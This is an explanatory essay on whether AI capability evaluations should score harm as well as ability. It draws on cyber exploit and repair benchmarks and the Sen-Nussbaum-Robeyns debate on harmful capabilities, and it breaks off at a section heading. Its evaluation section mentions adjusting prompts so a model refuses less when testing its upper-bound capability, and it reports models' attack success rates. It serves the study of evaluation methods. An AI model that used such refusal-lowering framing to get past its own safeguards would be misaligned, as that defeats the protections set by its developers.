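# Whether capability evaluations should score harm as well as ability

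## What a capability evaluation measures and where value can enter

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as mathematical problems, legal questions or programming jobs, and reports how well it does them. Companies run these tests on new models before release, government institutes run their own, and buyers and regulators read the results. A higher score usually looks like good news, but for some abilities it is good news for one group of people and bad news for another. People disagree about whether evaluators should include that difference in the evaluation or leave it for someone else to judge.

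### One ability with two uses

Finding flaws in software is one such ability. Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. Someone who finds a vulnerability can write a patch that removes it or an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The work of finding it is the same in both cases and consists of reading the program, guessing where it might fail, and testing the guess.

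In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic limited access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than forty others, so that they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. A month later Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws.

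In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the economist Thomas Mosk (2026) compared the firms that had access to the model with technology firms in China and Russia, which could not obtain it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, even though disclosure also informs attackers. The evidence is limited because it covers only the flaws that firms published, it cannot show whether users installed the fixes, and Anthropic chose which firms took part.

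Mosk reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model and found that it solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. In three attempts out of ten, it also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that had no active defenders. These figures measure the model's ability to attack. A reader could not have learned from them that software companies would spend the following months using the model to repair their own products, or what criminals would have done with it had Anthropic sold access to everyone. It is not obvious that a test should try to show either.

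### Basic terms

The *capability* of an AI system is what it would reliably succeed at if it tried, whether or not it normally does so, though what "trying" means for a machine needs some philosophical care. A model that can write a working exploit has that capability even if it refuses every request for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. This definition is value-neutral because it doesn't depend on whether the task is worth doing.

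*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a subject can do and a *propensity* as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but has a bias about gender or age. Its allocations are unfair or inefficient even though it could produce the best one.

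A *refusal* is a response that declines a request, such as a short apology when the user asked for attack code. Developers train models to refuse, and trained refusal is one kind of *safeguard*, a measure that limits harmful use without necessarily removing the ability. Other safeguards include restricted access and filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for three tiers of access to its most capable models, with weaker blocking than ordinary customers get. The model has the ability in either case, and the safeguard determines how much of it a given customer can use.

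An ability has *dual use* when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, describes its subject as dual use because defenders can use such attacks to decide which flaws to fix first and attackers can use them to cut their costs. *Harmful valence* is the negative value of an ability's possible uses, as distinct from the ability's level. If one model writes exploits and another translates poetry, each as well as a leading professional in that field, their abilities have the same level but very different harmful valence.

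### The steps of an evaluation

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides an evaluation into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A finer division makes it easier to see where considerations of harm enter. The evaluator chooses an ability, chooses tasks to represent it, draws out the system's best performance, scores the results and compares them with a threshold, and then somebody decides what to do.

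Evaluators choose which ability to measure according to their purpose. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, gives two examples: comparing the capabilities of different models, and assessing the risk that people misuse a model for cyberattacks. The second purpose already involves a judgement about harm. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers sign, includes similar judgements. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An ability chosen because of its harmful uses can still receive an entirely neutral score, so a judgement about harm at this step does not settle the judgements made at later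 steps.

No evaluator can test an ability everywhere it might appear, so evaluations use a sample of tasks, and what the result means depends on that sample. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates this with mazes. The percentage of mazes that a system solves depends on how hard the mazes were. The size of the largest maze it can reliably solve is closer to a property of the system, which is what Burden argues evaluations should aim to measure. He also notes that an evaluator may sample tasks as they naturally occur or deliberately favour the more important ones. If "important" means "dangerous", a judgement about harm has shaped the sample. The same general skill with code will look like skill at breaking into systems if every task is a break-in, and like skill at maintenance if every task is a repair. Sometimes the test itself is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues explain that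 researchers on biological weapons risk often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because the real task could break national security law or an international treaty.

*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a system's best performance, for example by rewording the instructions, supplying tools or allowing more computing time. If the evaluator does too little, the test understates the system's ability. Bengio and colleagues mention models that reportedly showed greater cyber capabilities than pre-release testing had measured, after outside parties built extra software around them. How much effort to make is partly a question about harm. An appendix to the EU Code, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), says developers must use methods that match the capabilities of potential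 misusers as well as the model's expected use, so they have to consider how capable an attacker might be.

Refusals complicate this step. NAAIMES notes that an evaluator who wants to measure the upper bound of a capability may need to adjust the prompts so that the model refuses less often. An evaluator who wants to know how the model will respond to an ordinary customer has reason to leave the refusals in. But a low score could then come from a weak model or from a capable one with a good safeguard, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing tests of propensity for failing to separate causes like these.

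Evaluators then score the answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) separates the criterion, the aspect of an answer that makes it good, from the metric, the formula that turns that aspect into a number. It warns that evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the number suits the goal. For example, blocking one exploit does not always repair a flaw. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk et al., 2026) examined 524 stretches of testing on defenders' work in which the original exploit no longer succeeded, and in 92 of them a different exploit did. A metric that checks only the first exploit would have counted those flaws as repaired. Evaluators can also include harm directly in the score by deducting points for successful attacks or for compliance with dangerous requests.

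A threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further protection. Setting one involves an explicit and deliberate judgement about harm. OpenAI, for instance, treats a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (quoted by Bengio and colleagues). Where to set the threshold also depends on what people can already do without the system, because an ability adds little danger if a search engine provides the same help.

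The last step is to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or test again. Publishing the evaluation is also a decision. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in mobile applications, uncovered 23 unreported flaws while it was being built and run. The researchers told the software's maintainers, described only the flaws that were already public, and withheld the exploits and run logs because they would have given attackers working exploits.

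### Three ways to report the result

One set of results shows how much the reporting format can affect readers' conclusions. Heldt and colleagues gave three AI systems the same 209 publicly known software flaws twice, once to exploit and once to repair. An attack counted as a success if it visibly triggered the flaw, and a repair counted if the patched program still built and the attack no longer had a visible effect.

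| System | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired | Repaired minus exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −23 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −47 |

An evaluator who holds that a test should report ability alone would publish the counts as measures of skill and leave harm to whoever decides on release. On these counts GPT-5.5 is the most able system at both jobs. The argument for this approach is that a test can establish the level of an ability, while the harm depends on who gets access, which safeguards are in place and how fast defenders patch, all of which lie outside the test. Mosk's findings fit that argument, since they concern a powerful attacking tool in the hands of defenders. A neutral score also stays valid when the developer changes the safeguards. Critics can answer that the neutrality is incomplete, because evaluators have often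 used harm to decide which ability to test and how hard to push the system. They can add that readers take a bare high number as praise. Carro and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who competes on exploit scores has a reason to build better exploit writers.

Building harm into what the test measures would remove that reason. If successful attacks count against a system, the ranking rewards what most people want from the technology. There is a similar, older debate about whether a person's power to harm others belongs among the capabilities that a society should count and protect. The last column of the table is a crude version of a score that counts harm, and it puts GPT-5.3-Codex first. But GPT-5.3-Codex repaired three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5, and it ranks higher because it failed at forty more attacks. Heldt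 and colleagues make the same point about the gap. They also found GPT-5.3-Codex's small lead of repair over attack statistically inconclusive. A supporter might accept this and still prefer a system that is worse at attacking, but a company looking for the best repair tool would choose differently. Any combined score also has to set how many repairs offset one successful attack, and there is no special reason for the one-for-one rate used here.

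The remaining option is to score ability and harm on separate scales and report both. In Burden's notation, *R*(*π*, *μ*) is the response that evaluators record when system *π* attempts task *μ*, and *R* can be a list of numbers, such as one for performance and one for safety. Reporting two numbers preserves differences that a single number would hide. In a further experiment by Heldt and colleagues, on software whose flaws were not public, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average repair score, 0.217 out of 1, but their attack scores were 0.600 and 0.044. With separate scores, however, readers have to do the weighing themselves, and two readers may weigh them differently. An attack score is also still a measure of ability, and turning it into a measure of harm requires estimating who would carry out the attacks and what damage they would do.

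### Who relies on the result

Developers use capability evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs and who may have access to it, and a report that doesn't separate the model's ability from its refusals can mislead them. This problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove many safeguards from such models, so a low score caused by refusals would be weak evidence of what the model could do soon after release.

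Methods that find software flaws automatically help attackers as well as defenders. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security. A regulator who sees only a model's attack score may restrict a model that software companies need, or may approve one that also writes excellent exploits after seeing only its repair score.

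Evaluation results affect the public indirectly. NIST counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. When a hospital buys software, the hospital and its patients depend on how these people interpret the results. The patients are also affected by how much the same model can help someone trying to break into the hospital's systems.

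## Sen, Nussbaum and Robeyns on harmful human capabilities

The older debate is about people, and it grew out of the question in development economics of how to tell whether a country's inhabitants are living well. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticized the usual measures. Average income does not show how the poorest are doing, and satisfaction surveys can mislead because people who have lived for years with second-class status often adjust their wishes to it. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are actually able to do and to be. Scholars call this the capability approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it into a partial theory of social justice.

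People are able to cheat, pollute and beat one another. Capability theorists must either explain why these abilities don't count as capabilities or accept that a society can't simply aim to give its members more capabilities.

### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person is or does. Examples in Robeyns (2017), *Core Ideas and the Framework*, include being well nourished, caring for a child and voting, as well as being depressed, taking drugs and belonging to a criminal network. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Travelling is a functioning, and a woman who stays at home but could travel if she wanted to has the corresponding capability.

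An opportunity that exists only on paper is not a capability. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, describes women who have a legal right to take part in politics but lack the capability because they face violence if they leave the house.

Owning a bicycle makes a person mobile only if she is fit enough to ride and has learned how, her society allows women to cycle, and there are usable roads. Robeyns calls these influences *conversion factors*, because they determine how much functioning a person can get out of a resource, and she classes them as personal, social or environmental.

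Capabilities to do harm also depend on a person's surroundings. In Robeyns's example, would-be rapists have the capability to rape in a country where the law permits it, as it does within marriage in many countries. They also have it where the law forbids rape but nobody punishes it, or where social norms excuse the act and other men help. Because the capability depends partly on courts, police and neighbours, a government can remove or at least reduce it without changing the man physically.

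### Central, trivial and bad freedoms

In *Development as Freedom* (1999) Sen wrote of freedom as a general social good, with capabilities as instances of it. Nussbaum doubts that promoting freedom in general is even a coherent project. When rich people are free to make large donations to political campaigns, other people's votes are worth less. When businesses are free to pollute, citizens are less free to enjoy a clean environment, and landowners who are free to keep all their land can block reforms that would open up many opportunities to the poor. She adds that conflict of this kind is built into the idea of freedom, since one person is free to do something only if others are constrained from interfering. To say that a society has become freer, one must therefore say whose freedom has grown, and freedom to do what. (Some economists and philosophers have tried to get round this by ranking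 whole sets of options according to how much freedom they offer.)

Nussbaum also argues that promoting freedom in general would be the wrong project even if it were coherent, because freedoms differ in value. Some, such as the right to vote, are central, and a just society owes them to every citizen. Others are trivial, such as a motorcyclist's freedom to ride without a helmet, which a society can restrict or allow without becoming more or less just. And some freedoms are bad. Her clearest example is a husband's freedom to have intercourse with his wife whether or not she consents. Most societies, she writes, have treated this as a male prerogative, and men have resented the laws that ended it. When she was writing, about half of the American states still did not treat the act as genuine rape. She thinks feminists who campaigned against the prerogative should openly acknowledge that they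 wanted to restrict liberty, because nobody can achieve justice for women without limiting what men are free to do.

How much people want a freedom is a poor guide to its importance. Nussbaum notes that motorcyclists might pay a good deal to ride without helmets, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote and some would want to be paid to vote. An economist who valued both freedoms by what people would pay might rank riding without a helmet above voting. Nussbaum accepts that a helmet law imposes a loss on the motorcyclist, perhaps a large one, but she denies that it is the same kind of loss as losing the vote, which no citizen should have to bear.

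Nussbaum's examples of harmful capabilities are not all bad in the same way. Rape within marriage is always wrong. Pollution, she says, becomes bad beyond a certain point, and large campaign donations are bad "in many circumstances". One factory's smoke may hurt nobody while the smoke of a hundred makes a city ill, and the harm done by a donation depends on how unequal incomes are and how much advertising influences voters. These differences matter for Sen's reply to her.

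### The exchange in Bielefeld

Nussbaum first presented her paper at a conference on Sen's work in Bielefeld, Germany, in July 2001. She reports that Sen said in the discussion that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which is good in itself even though men can use it to beat women.

This is an opponent's report of a spoken remark, and she may have left out qualifications that Sen made. In the passages from 1993, 2004 and 2005 that *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities* (Crocker, 2008) quotes, Sen instead argues about who should select the valuable capabilities and for what purpose, and the comparison with strength does not appear. It is safer to treat the comparison as one possible defence of freedom in general than as Sen's settled view.

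This defence has some appeal. Strength lets a man carry a child out of a burning house, and nobody would want to weaken all men to prevent beatings. It seems natural to blame the man who misuses his strength rather than the strength itself.

Nussbaum was not satisfied, because "so much depends on how one specifies the freedoms in question." She answered that some freedoms include injustice in their definition. Her examples were the freedom to rape one's wife without penalty, the freedom to put up a sign that excludes Black people, and an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, sex or religion. It would be absurd to call these good in themselves and bad only in use, since every use of them is an injustice. The freedom to ride without a helmet doesn't fit Sen's formula either, because Nussbaum would call it neutral and trivial in itself, and probably bad in use.

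Sen's comparison has a further weakness. In Robeyns's terms, strength is closer to a personal conversion factor, like physical fitness in the bicycle example, and is not itself a capability. A husband's capability to beat his wife without consequences consists of his strength together with a police force that ignores her calls, a court that doesn't convict, and perhaps her lack of money to leave. One can agree with Sen that the strength is good and with Nussbaum that the capability is bad, because they were, to some extent, talking about different things. Nussbaum's phrase "without penalty" shows that she had the legal and social arrangement in mind.

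Sen could still hold that every freedom is good in itself, even when other considerations outweigh it. On this view, a husband loses something of value when marital rape is outlawed, but his wife gains far more. The position is consistent, and it doesn't have to measure his loss by how much he minds. But it requires a legislature to count his loss as a drawback of protecting his wife, and Nussbaum finds it absurd to count it at all. If a defender of the position replies that the loss has almost no weight, then calling the freedom good in itself no longer makes any practical difference.

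Nussbaum's answer also has a difficulty, because almost any freedom can look good or bad depending on how narrowly one describes it. A man's freedom to walk about his city at night is plainly good under that description. But it includes the freedom to walk to his former wife's house and frighten her, which has injustice in its definition as surely as any of Nussbaum's examples. If a narrow description that includes a wrong were enough to show that a freedom is bad, every good freedom would contain bad ones. A defender of Sen can instead broaden the description, treating the freedom to rape one's wife as part of a broad freedom from state interference in the home that only some husbands misuse, but with enough broadening no freedom would ever be bad.

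Neither of them states a rule for choosing the right description, but some of their examples suggest that a society can reasonably judge separately whatever it can grant or withhold separately. Legislators can make rape within marriage a crime without restricting the rest of married life, so they have good reason to consider the freedom to commit it by itself. They can't remove a man's strength for beating people without also removing his strength for lifting things, but they can punish the beating, which is also narrow enough for the law to single out. The walk through the city is a mixed case. A court can order one man to stay away from one address, so it would be foolish to describe the freedom at stake as freedom of movement in general.

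Robeyns observes that public policy usually aims at general capabilities, such as being able to read, while individuals care about specific ones, such as reading a newspaper, a street sign or the Koran. A school that teaches children to read cannot limit how they later use that skill. So general descriptions of capabilities suit schools and roads, while narrower ones suit criminal law.

Describing a freedom broadly does not always make it look better. Nussbaum regards property rights as good up to a point and includes the ability to hold property on her list of central capabilities. But in India some large landowners held their land under laws that discriminated against women, and early Supreme Court decisions gave those laws constitutional protection. She thinks it a mistake to define the capability to hold property so broadly that it covers these landowners' holdings, because women need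 equal access to land. She similarly argues that a just society can equalise access to the social conditions of health, but not the ability to be healthy, which depends partly on luck. In both cases, the wording of the capability determines what people can claim from their government.

Even with a sensible rule about descriptions, Nussbaum's answer covers only some of the freedoms she calls bad. Giving money to a candidate and running a factory that emits smoke are not unjust by definition. One could redefine the second as polluting beyond the point where people fall ill, but finding that point takes empirical evidence as well as philosophy. For these cases she has to rely on her other argument, that freedoms conflict and a society must decide which of them matter more. That argument shows that calling every freedom good doesn't help a society decide, though it doesn't show that Sen is wrong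 to call each one good in itself.

### Robeyns's case for neutral definitions

Like Nussbaum, Stewart and Deneulin (2002) pressed the point about harmful capabilities. In *Amartya Sen's contribution to development thinking*, they observed that some capabilities, such as the capability to commit murder, have negative value, and that others, such as riding a one-wheeled bicycle, are trivial. They concluded that anyone who uses the approach must separate the valuable capabilities from the rest, and then the unimportant ones from the harmful ones. The article also criticised Sen's view of democracy and his focus on individuals, and Sen replied that these two criticisms conflict.

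A theorist can act on Stewart and Deneulin's conclusion in two ways. She can define functionings as only those beings and doings that people have reason to value, in which case murder is not a functioning and the opportunity to commit it is not a capability. Or she can define both terms neutrally, so that murder counts as a functioning, and evaluate it as bad afterwards.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues for the neutral definition. She had made the case briefly a year earlier in *Capabilitarianism* (2016), as part of a critique of Nussbaum's account of what all capability theories share. Human life, she says, consists of ill-being as well as well-being. Painful and incurable illness, severe stress and acts of unjustified violence are all part of what people are or do, and a description of someone's life that left them out would be incomplete.

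Robeyns's main argument is that assessing how people's lives are going takes two decisions, made in order. The assessor first chooses what kind of thing to look at, such as income, happiness, or functionings and capabilities, which philosophers call choosing an evaluative space. An assessor who chooses functionings and capabilities must then decide which of them are valuable. Both decisions involve values, and Robeyns holds that each needs its own justification. Sen's argument that money is only a means to other things supports choosing capabilities over income, but it gives no reason to rank the ability to vote above the ability to ride a motorcycle without a helmet.

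A definition that admits only valuable functionings merges the decision about whether something is a capability with the decision about whether it is good, which causes problems when people disagree about its value. Robeyns asks whether sex work is bad for the adults who do it or a capability worth having. She asks the same about parents' freedom not to vaccinate their children against polio or measles, and about a rule that stops employees of competitive firms from reading their email in the evening. Under the value-laden definition, someone who thinks the freedom to refuse vaccines is bad has to deny that it is a capability, so her disagreement with someone who values it becomes an argument about the word "capability". With the neutral definition, they can agree that some parents have this capability, count them, and then argue about whether it is a good thing.

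Robeyns is neutral about individual functionings and capabilities, but she doesn't claim that the whole approach is free of values, since choosing capabilities over income or happiness is already a judgement about what matters. Her neutrality also affects the goal of policy. Sabina Alkire, a development economist, had described the approach as judging social arrangements by how much freedom people have to achieve functionings they value. Robeyns thinks this needs at least one addition, because lives also go better when they contain less violence and stress. An assessor who defines functionings neutrally therefore can't treat a longer list of them as progress, and has to subtract the harmful ones.

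Robeyns's most detailed example is unpaid care. Looking after a child or an ageing parent can be one of the best things in a person's life, and many parents would like to work less to do more of it. But people, mostly women, also provide a great deal of care because relatives expect it or because nobody else will do it. One hypothesis is that care is good for the carer up to a certain number of hours and bad beyond that. Suppose two women in a survey each spend forty hours a week caring for a relative. One cut back her paid work because she wanted to, and could have hired help. The other has a father with dementia, no money and no public services nearby. Both have the same functioning, and the survey would not show that caring is good for the first woman and may be ruining the second's life.

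Robeyns considers redescribing the capability until it is clearly good. "Providing care" could become the ability to provide hands-on care while also having a real choice not to. The choice is real only if the relative would still receive enough care of decent quality from someone else. The woman with the father has no such choice, so she lacks the redescribed capability, while the other woman has it. Robeyns accepts that this would often work in theory, but objects that researchers rarely have the information they would need. A person thinking about her own life can apply the extra conditions, and so can an anthropologist who spends months with a family, but a large survey usually records who provides care and for how long, and little about what would have happened if they had not.

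This objection is about data, so much of the difficulty with redescription would go away if researchers routinely asked carers what would happen if they stopped. Another objection, which Robeyns does not make, would remain. Whoever writes the improved description has to decide that a choice is real only when refusing does not leave the relative neglected, and that is a judgement about what one may fairly ask of a daughter. The redescription moves this judgement into the wording, where a reader of the statistics is unlikely to notice it. The theorist narrows the description of care to make sure that it is good, much as Nussbaum narrowed the description of a husband's freedom to show that it was bad, and both conclusions depend on conditions that the author chose.

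A capability can also seem good on its own but much less good once one considers what it rules out. Robeyns describes a poor single parent who could take a job with long hours and a long commute, or could stay at home and look after the children properly. She can do either but not both, so a researcher who counted the options separately would credit her with a freedom she doesn't have. Her case suggests that even a careful description of a capability is sometimes not enough to judge its value.

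Robeyns concedes that a value-laden definition may do less damage in studies of destitution, since everyone agrees that poor health, bad housing, bad sanitation, hunger and social exclusion are bad. Alkire and her colleagues built their Multidimensional Poverty Index from health, education and living standards, and few people would object to any of the three. When everybody wants all the functionings in a study, it hardly matters whether their value comes from the definition or from a later decision. The concession is sensible, but it depends on someone having already picked uncontroversial items. A researcher who used the same value-laden definition to study vaccination or sex work would be arguing about words again.

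### Who decides which capabilities count

Neutral definitions postpone the decision about value, and somebody still has to make it. Nussbaum makes it herself, by argument, and offers the result to every nation. She starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and arrives at ten central capabilities:

1. life of normal length
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity, which includes security against assault and domestic violence
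4. senses, imagination and thought
5. emotions
6. practical reason, meaning the ability to form and examine a plan of life
7. affiliation with others, on terms of equal dignity
8. concern for other species
9. play
10. control over one's political and material environment

A society that doesn't guarantee all ten to every citizen, up to some threshold, is not fully just, however rich it is. Citizens don't have to use them. The Amish, an American religious community, think it wrong to take part in politics but can still support everyone's right to vote.

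Nussbaum's list of central capabilities leaves out harmful ones. Crocker quotes an earlier book in which Nussbaum says that only some human abilities make a moral claim on others, and that the capacity for cruelty does not. The wording of the list excludes some harmful capabilities. For example, it includes the ability to feel "justified anger", so it does not protect unjustified anger. The list excludes more of them by protecting the victim's capabilities. A husband's freedom to rape is incompatible with his wife's bodily integrity, which the list guarantees. Crocker also describes a rule in Nussbaum's theory that resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle. The state should step in to protect a person's central capabilities when, and only when, other people or the state itself threaten them. A capability on the list can therefore still have limits on its exercise.

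Sen declined to draw up a list of this kind, and he gives two reasons in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen, 2004). The first is that people assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or defining human rights, and each purpose calls for a different selection. The second is that the public should select and weigh capabilities through open discussion, and a list "fixed and final" for every purpose would ignore whatever people learn later. Sen does not object to all lists. Crocker notes that he supported the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers only purchasing power, length of life and education, as a simple way to compare countries.

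The charge that Nussbaum's list is fixed is only partly fair. She calls it open-ended, has revised it after criticism, and leaves each nation to work out the details through its own legislature and courts. She recommends it as a basis for persuasion, and allows sanctions or force only against grave crimes. But she holds that people can have an entitlement even if their nation fails to recognise it, so women's education is still a matter of justice in a country whose traditions deny it.

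Crocker, a philosopher of development, sides with Sen and raises several objections to Nussbaum's list. Nussbaum says the list follows from human dignity, but Crocker objects that she doesn't show how dignity leads to any particular item. It is hard to see, he writes, how the dignity of someone with advanced dementia depends on being able to play. He also objects to her procedure. Nussbaum values discussion, and conversations with women in India led her to put more weight on bodily integrity and property. But he thinks she treats public deliberation like a philosophy seminar. Philosophers look for the truth, or at least for reasoned agreement, while citizens have to settle on policies that will bind them all. If a philosopher writes the list and judges enforce it, Crocker sees a risk of rule by philosopher-kings or a handful of supreme court justices.

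Crocker also rejects Nussbaum's view of trade-offs. Nussbaum says that more of one central capability can't make up for too little of another, and that when a society can't provide them all, the choice is tragic. Crocker agrees that the loss is real. But communities regularly have to choose between security and civil liberties, or between protecting a species and creating jobs, and they need a way to choose. He would let them set priorities by democratic deliberation, with lists like Nussbaum's as a menu for discussion.

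Crocker seems to be right about trade-offs, since calling a choice tragic doesn't help a government with a limited budget decide what to do first. His proposal is less convincing for the freedoms that began the dispute. For most of history, public opinion in most places supported a husband's claim on his wife's body. People in a public discussion then would have protected the freedom to rape and might well have called it central. Crocker replies that he does not mean simple majority voting. He wants citizens to write and revise constitutional protections for the most basic capabilities, in a process where everyone takes part and minorities get a hearing.

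But a wife whose husband may beat her for speaking can't take part in public discussion on equal terms. For the discussion to be fair, she already needs physical safety, freedom of speech and probably some schooling, all of which are on Nussbaum's list. Nussbaum applies this argument to pluralism, writing that anyone who respects different ways of life must treat freedom of speech, association and religion as non-negotiable. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, reaches a similar conclusion about Sen. She argues that his procedure of public scrutiny can't avoid perfectionist assumptions about which ways of living are better than others. Public reasoning therefore seems to require a short list of capabilities before it begins, though the list could be much shorter than Nussbaum's ten.

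Robeyns thinks part of the quarrel comes from confusing the capability approach, which is a general framework, with the particular theories built on it. A theory of justice and a poverty index each need a selection of capabilities, but the two selections will differ, and the framework can't supply either. In her view, it is a mistake to criticise Sen for offering no list, unless he is proposing a specific theory that requires one. Nussbaum's demand is also conditional, since she says capabilities must be specified *if* they are to support a conception of social justice. She believes Sen already uses them that way, because he has spent his career calling particular laws and customs unjust.

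## Measuring freedom by counting options or by weighing them

Nussbaum doubted that anyone can coherently promote freedom in general, because one person's freedom so often takes away from another's. Some economists have studied the smaller problem of when one list of options gives a single person more freedom than another list. They call such a list an *opportunity set*, and they usually assume that the person can have any one option on it just by choosing it.

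Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses the example of Jill, a new graduate choosing an occupation. Suppose she can become a teacher or a civil engineer, and then an acquaintance offers her work forging banknotes. Does this third option make her freer?

### Three axioms that lead to counting

The simplest rule is to count the options, and on that rule she has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must use this rule. Write *A* ≽ *B* for "*A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*", *A* ≻ *B* for "*A* offers more", and *A* ~ *B* for "they offer the same". The ranking has to be transitive, so that if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*. Peragine and Romero-Medina (2001), in *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity*, state the axioms roughly as follows:

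- **Indifference:** {*x*} ~ {*y*} for all options *x* and *y*. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- **Monotonicity:** {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*} whenever *x* and *y* are different. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- **Independence:** *A* ≽ *B* if and only if *A* ∪ {*x*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*x*}, for any *x* that is in neither set. Adding the same new option to both sets, or taking it away from both, leaves their order unchanged.

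The theorem is that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one where *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many options as *B*.

To see how this happens in Jill's case, let *t*, *e*, *f* and *s* stand for teaching, engineering, forging banknotes and stealing cars, and compare {*t*, *e*} with {*f*, *s*}. By indifference, {*t*} ~ {*f*}. By independence, we can add *e* to both sides, so {*t*, *e*} ~ {*f*, *e*}. Indifference also gives {*e*} ~ {*s*}, and adding *f* to both sides gives {*f*, *e*} ~ {*f*, *s*}. By transitivity, {*t*, *e*} ~ {*f*, *s*}. A choice between two crimes therefore offers as much freedom as a choice between two professions, and the same steps work for any two pairs.

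Monotonicity then gives {*t*, *f*} ≻ {*t*}, and adding *e* to both sides gives {*t*, *e*, *f*} ≻ {*t*, *e*}. Since all pairs tie, any set of three options ranks above any set of two, and the same reasoning extends to sets of any finite size. So the forger's offer makes Jill freer, and she would be exactly as free if the offer had come from a hospital.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting options a "naive principle" and did not recommend it. They thought that at least one of the axioms behind it must be wrong.

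### Which axiom to reject

They suspected that independence was at fault, because it ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one commuter can travel only by red bus and another only by train. By indifference, they are equally free. If both can then also take a blue bus, by independence they are still equally free, although the first has gained only a different colour of bus and the second has gained another way to travel. Counting kinds of option instead of single options could fix this, but it would not solve the problem of Jill's forging, which is very unlike teaching and would count as a new kind of work when a job at a second school might not.

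Sen traced the problem with counting options to the assumption that all sets containing a single option offer equal freedom. If he would like to walk home from the office, he wrote, it would be absurd to say that he has the same effective freedom when he can only hop home on one leg as when he can only walk normally. The objection also applies to larger sets, since three options that a person finds dreadful give her less freedom than three that she finds excellent. Sen also argues that wiping out malaria in a region makes its inhabitants freer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* points out that this doesn't increase the number of their options, because they lose the "option" of living in a malarial area.

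Anyone who thinks that bad options add no freedom should reject the indifference axiom. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden showed why in a short proof in 1982, before Pattanaik and Xu published their theorem. Suppose that a new option adds freedom if and only if some reasonable person would choose it over everything already in the set, and that every reasonable person prefers teaching to forging. Then adding teaching to {*f*} increases freedom, so {*t*, *f*} ≻ {*f*}. Adding forging to {*t*} does not, so {*t*, *f*} ~ {*t*}. But indifference implies {*t*} ~ {*f*}, and together these three relations imply that {*t*, *f*} is freer than itself. The proof doesn't use the independence axiom, so rejecting independence would not avoid the contradiction.

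Foster reaches the same diagnosis by weakening the other two axioms. If monotonicity requires only that a second option never reduces freedom, two rankings remain, counting and a trivial ranking on which all sets are equally free. This is because if forging adds nothing to {*t*}, then engineering adds nothing either, since {*t*, *e*} ~ {*t*, *f*}. If we also weaken independence, so that it covers adding an option to both sets but not removing one, the only other possibilities are rules that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. None of these rules distinguishes teaching from forging. Foster adds that counting is reasonable when we know only how many options there are, but we usually know more.

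Even the weak form of monotonicity depends on Jill controlling the choice. Foster notes that if a mortal enemy picked from her menu, she would want the menu whose worst option was least bad, and adding options could only hurt her. Similarly, if Jill owes the forger money and he can threaten her, she may be worse off for having his offer, even though she would never willingly accept it.

### What quality can and cannot repair

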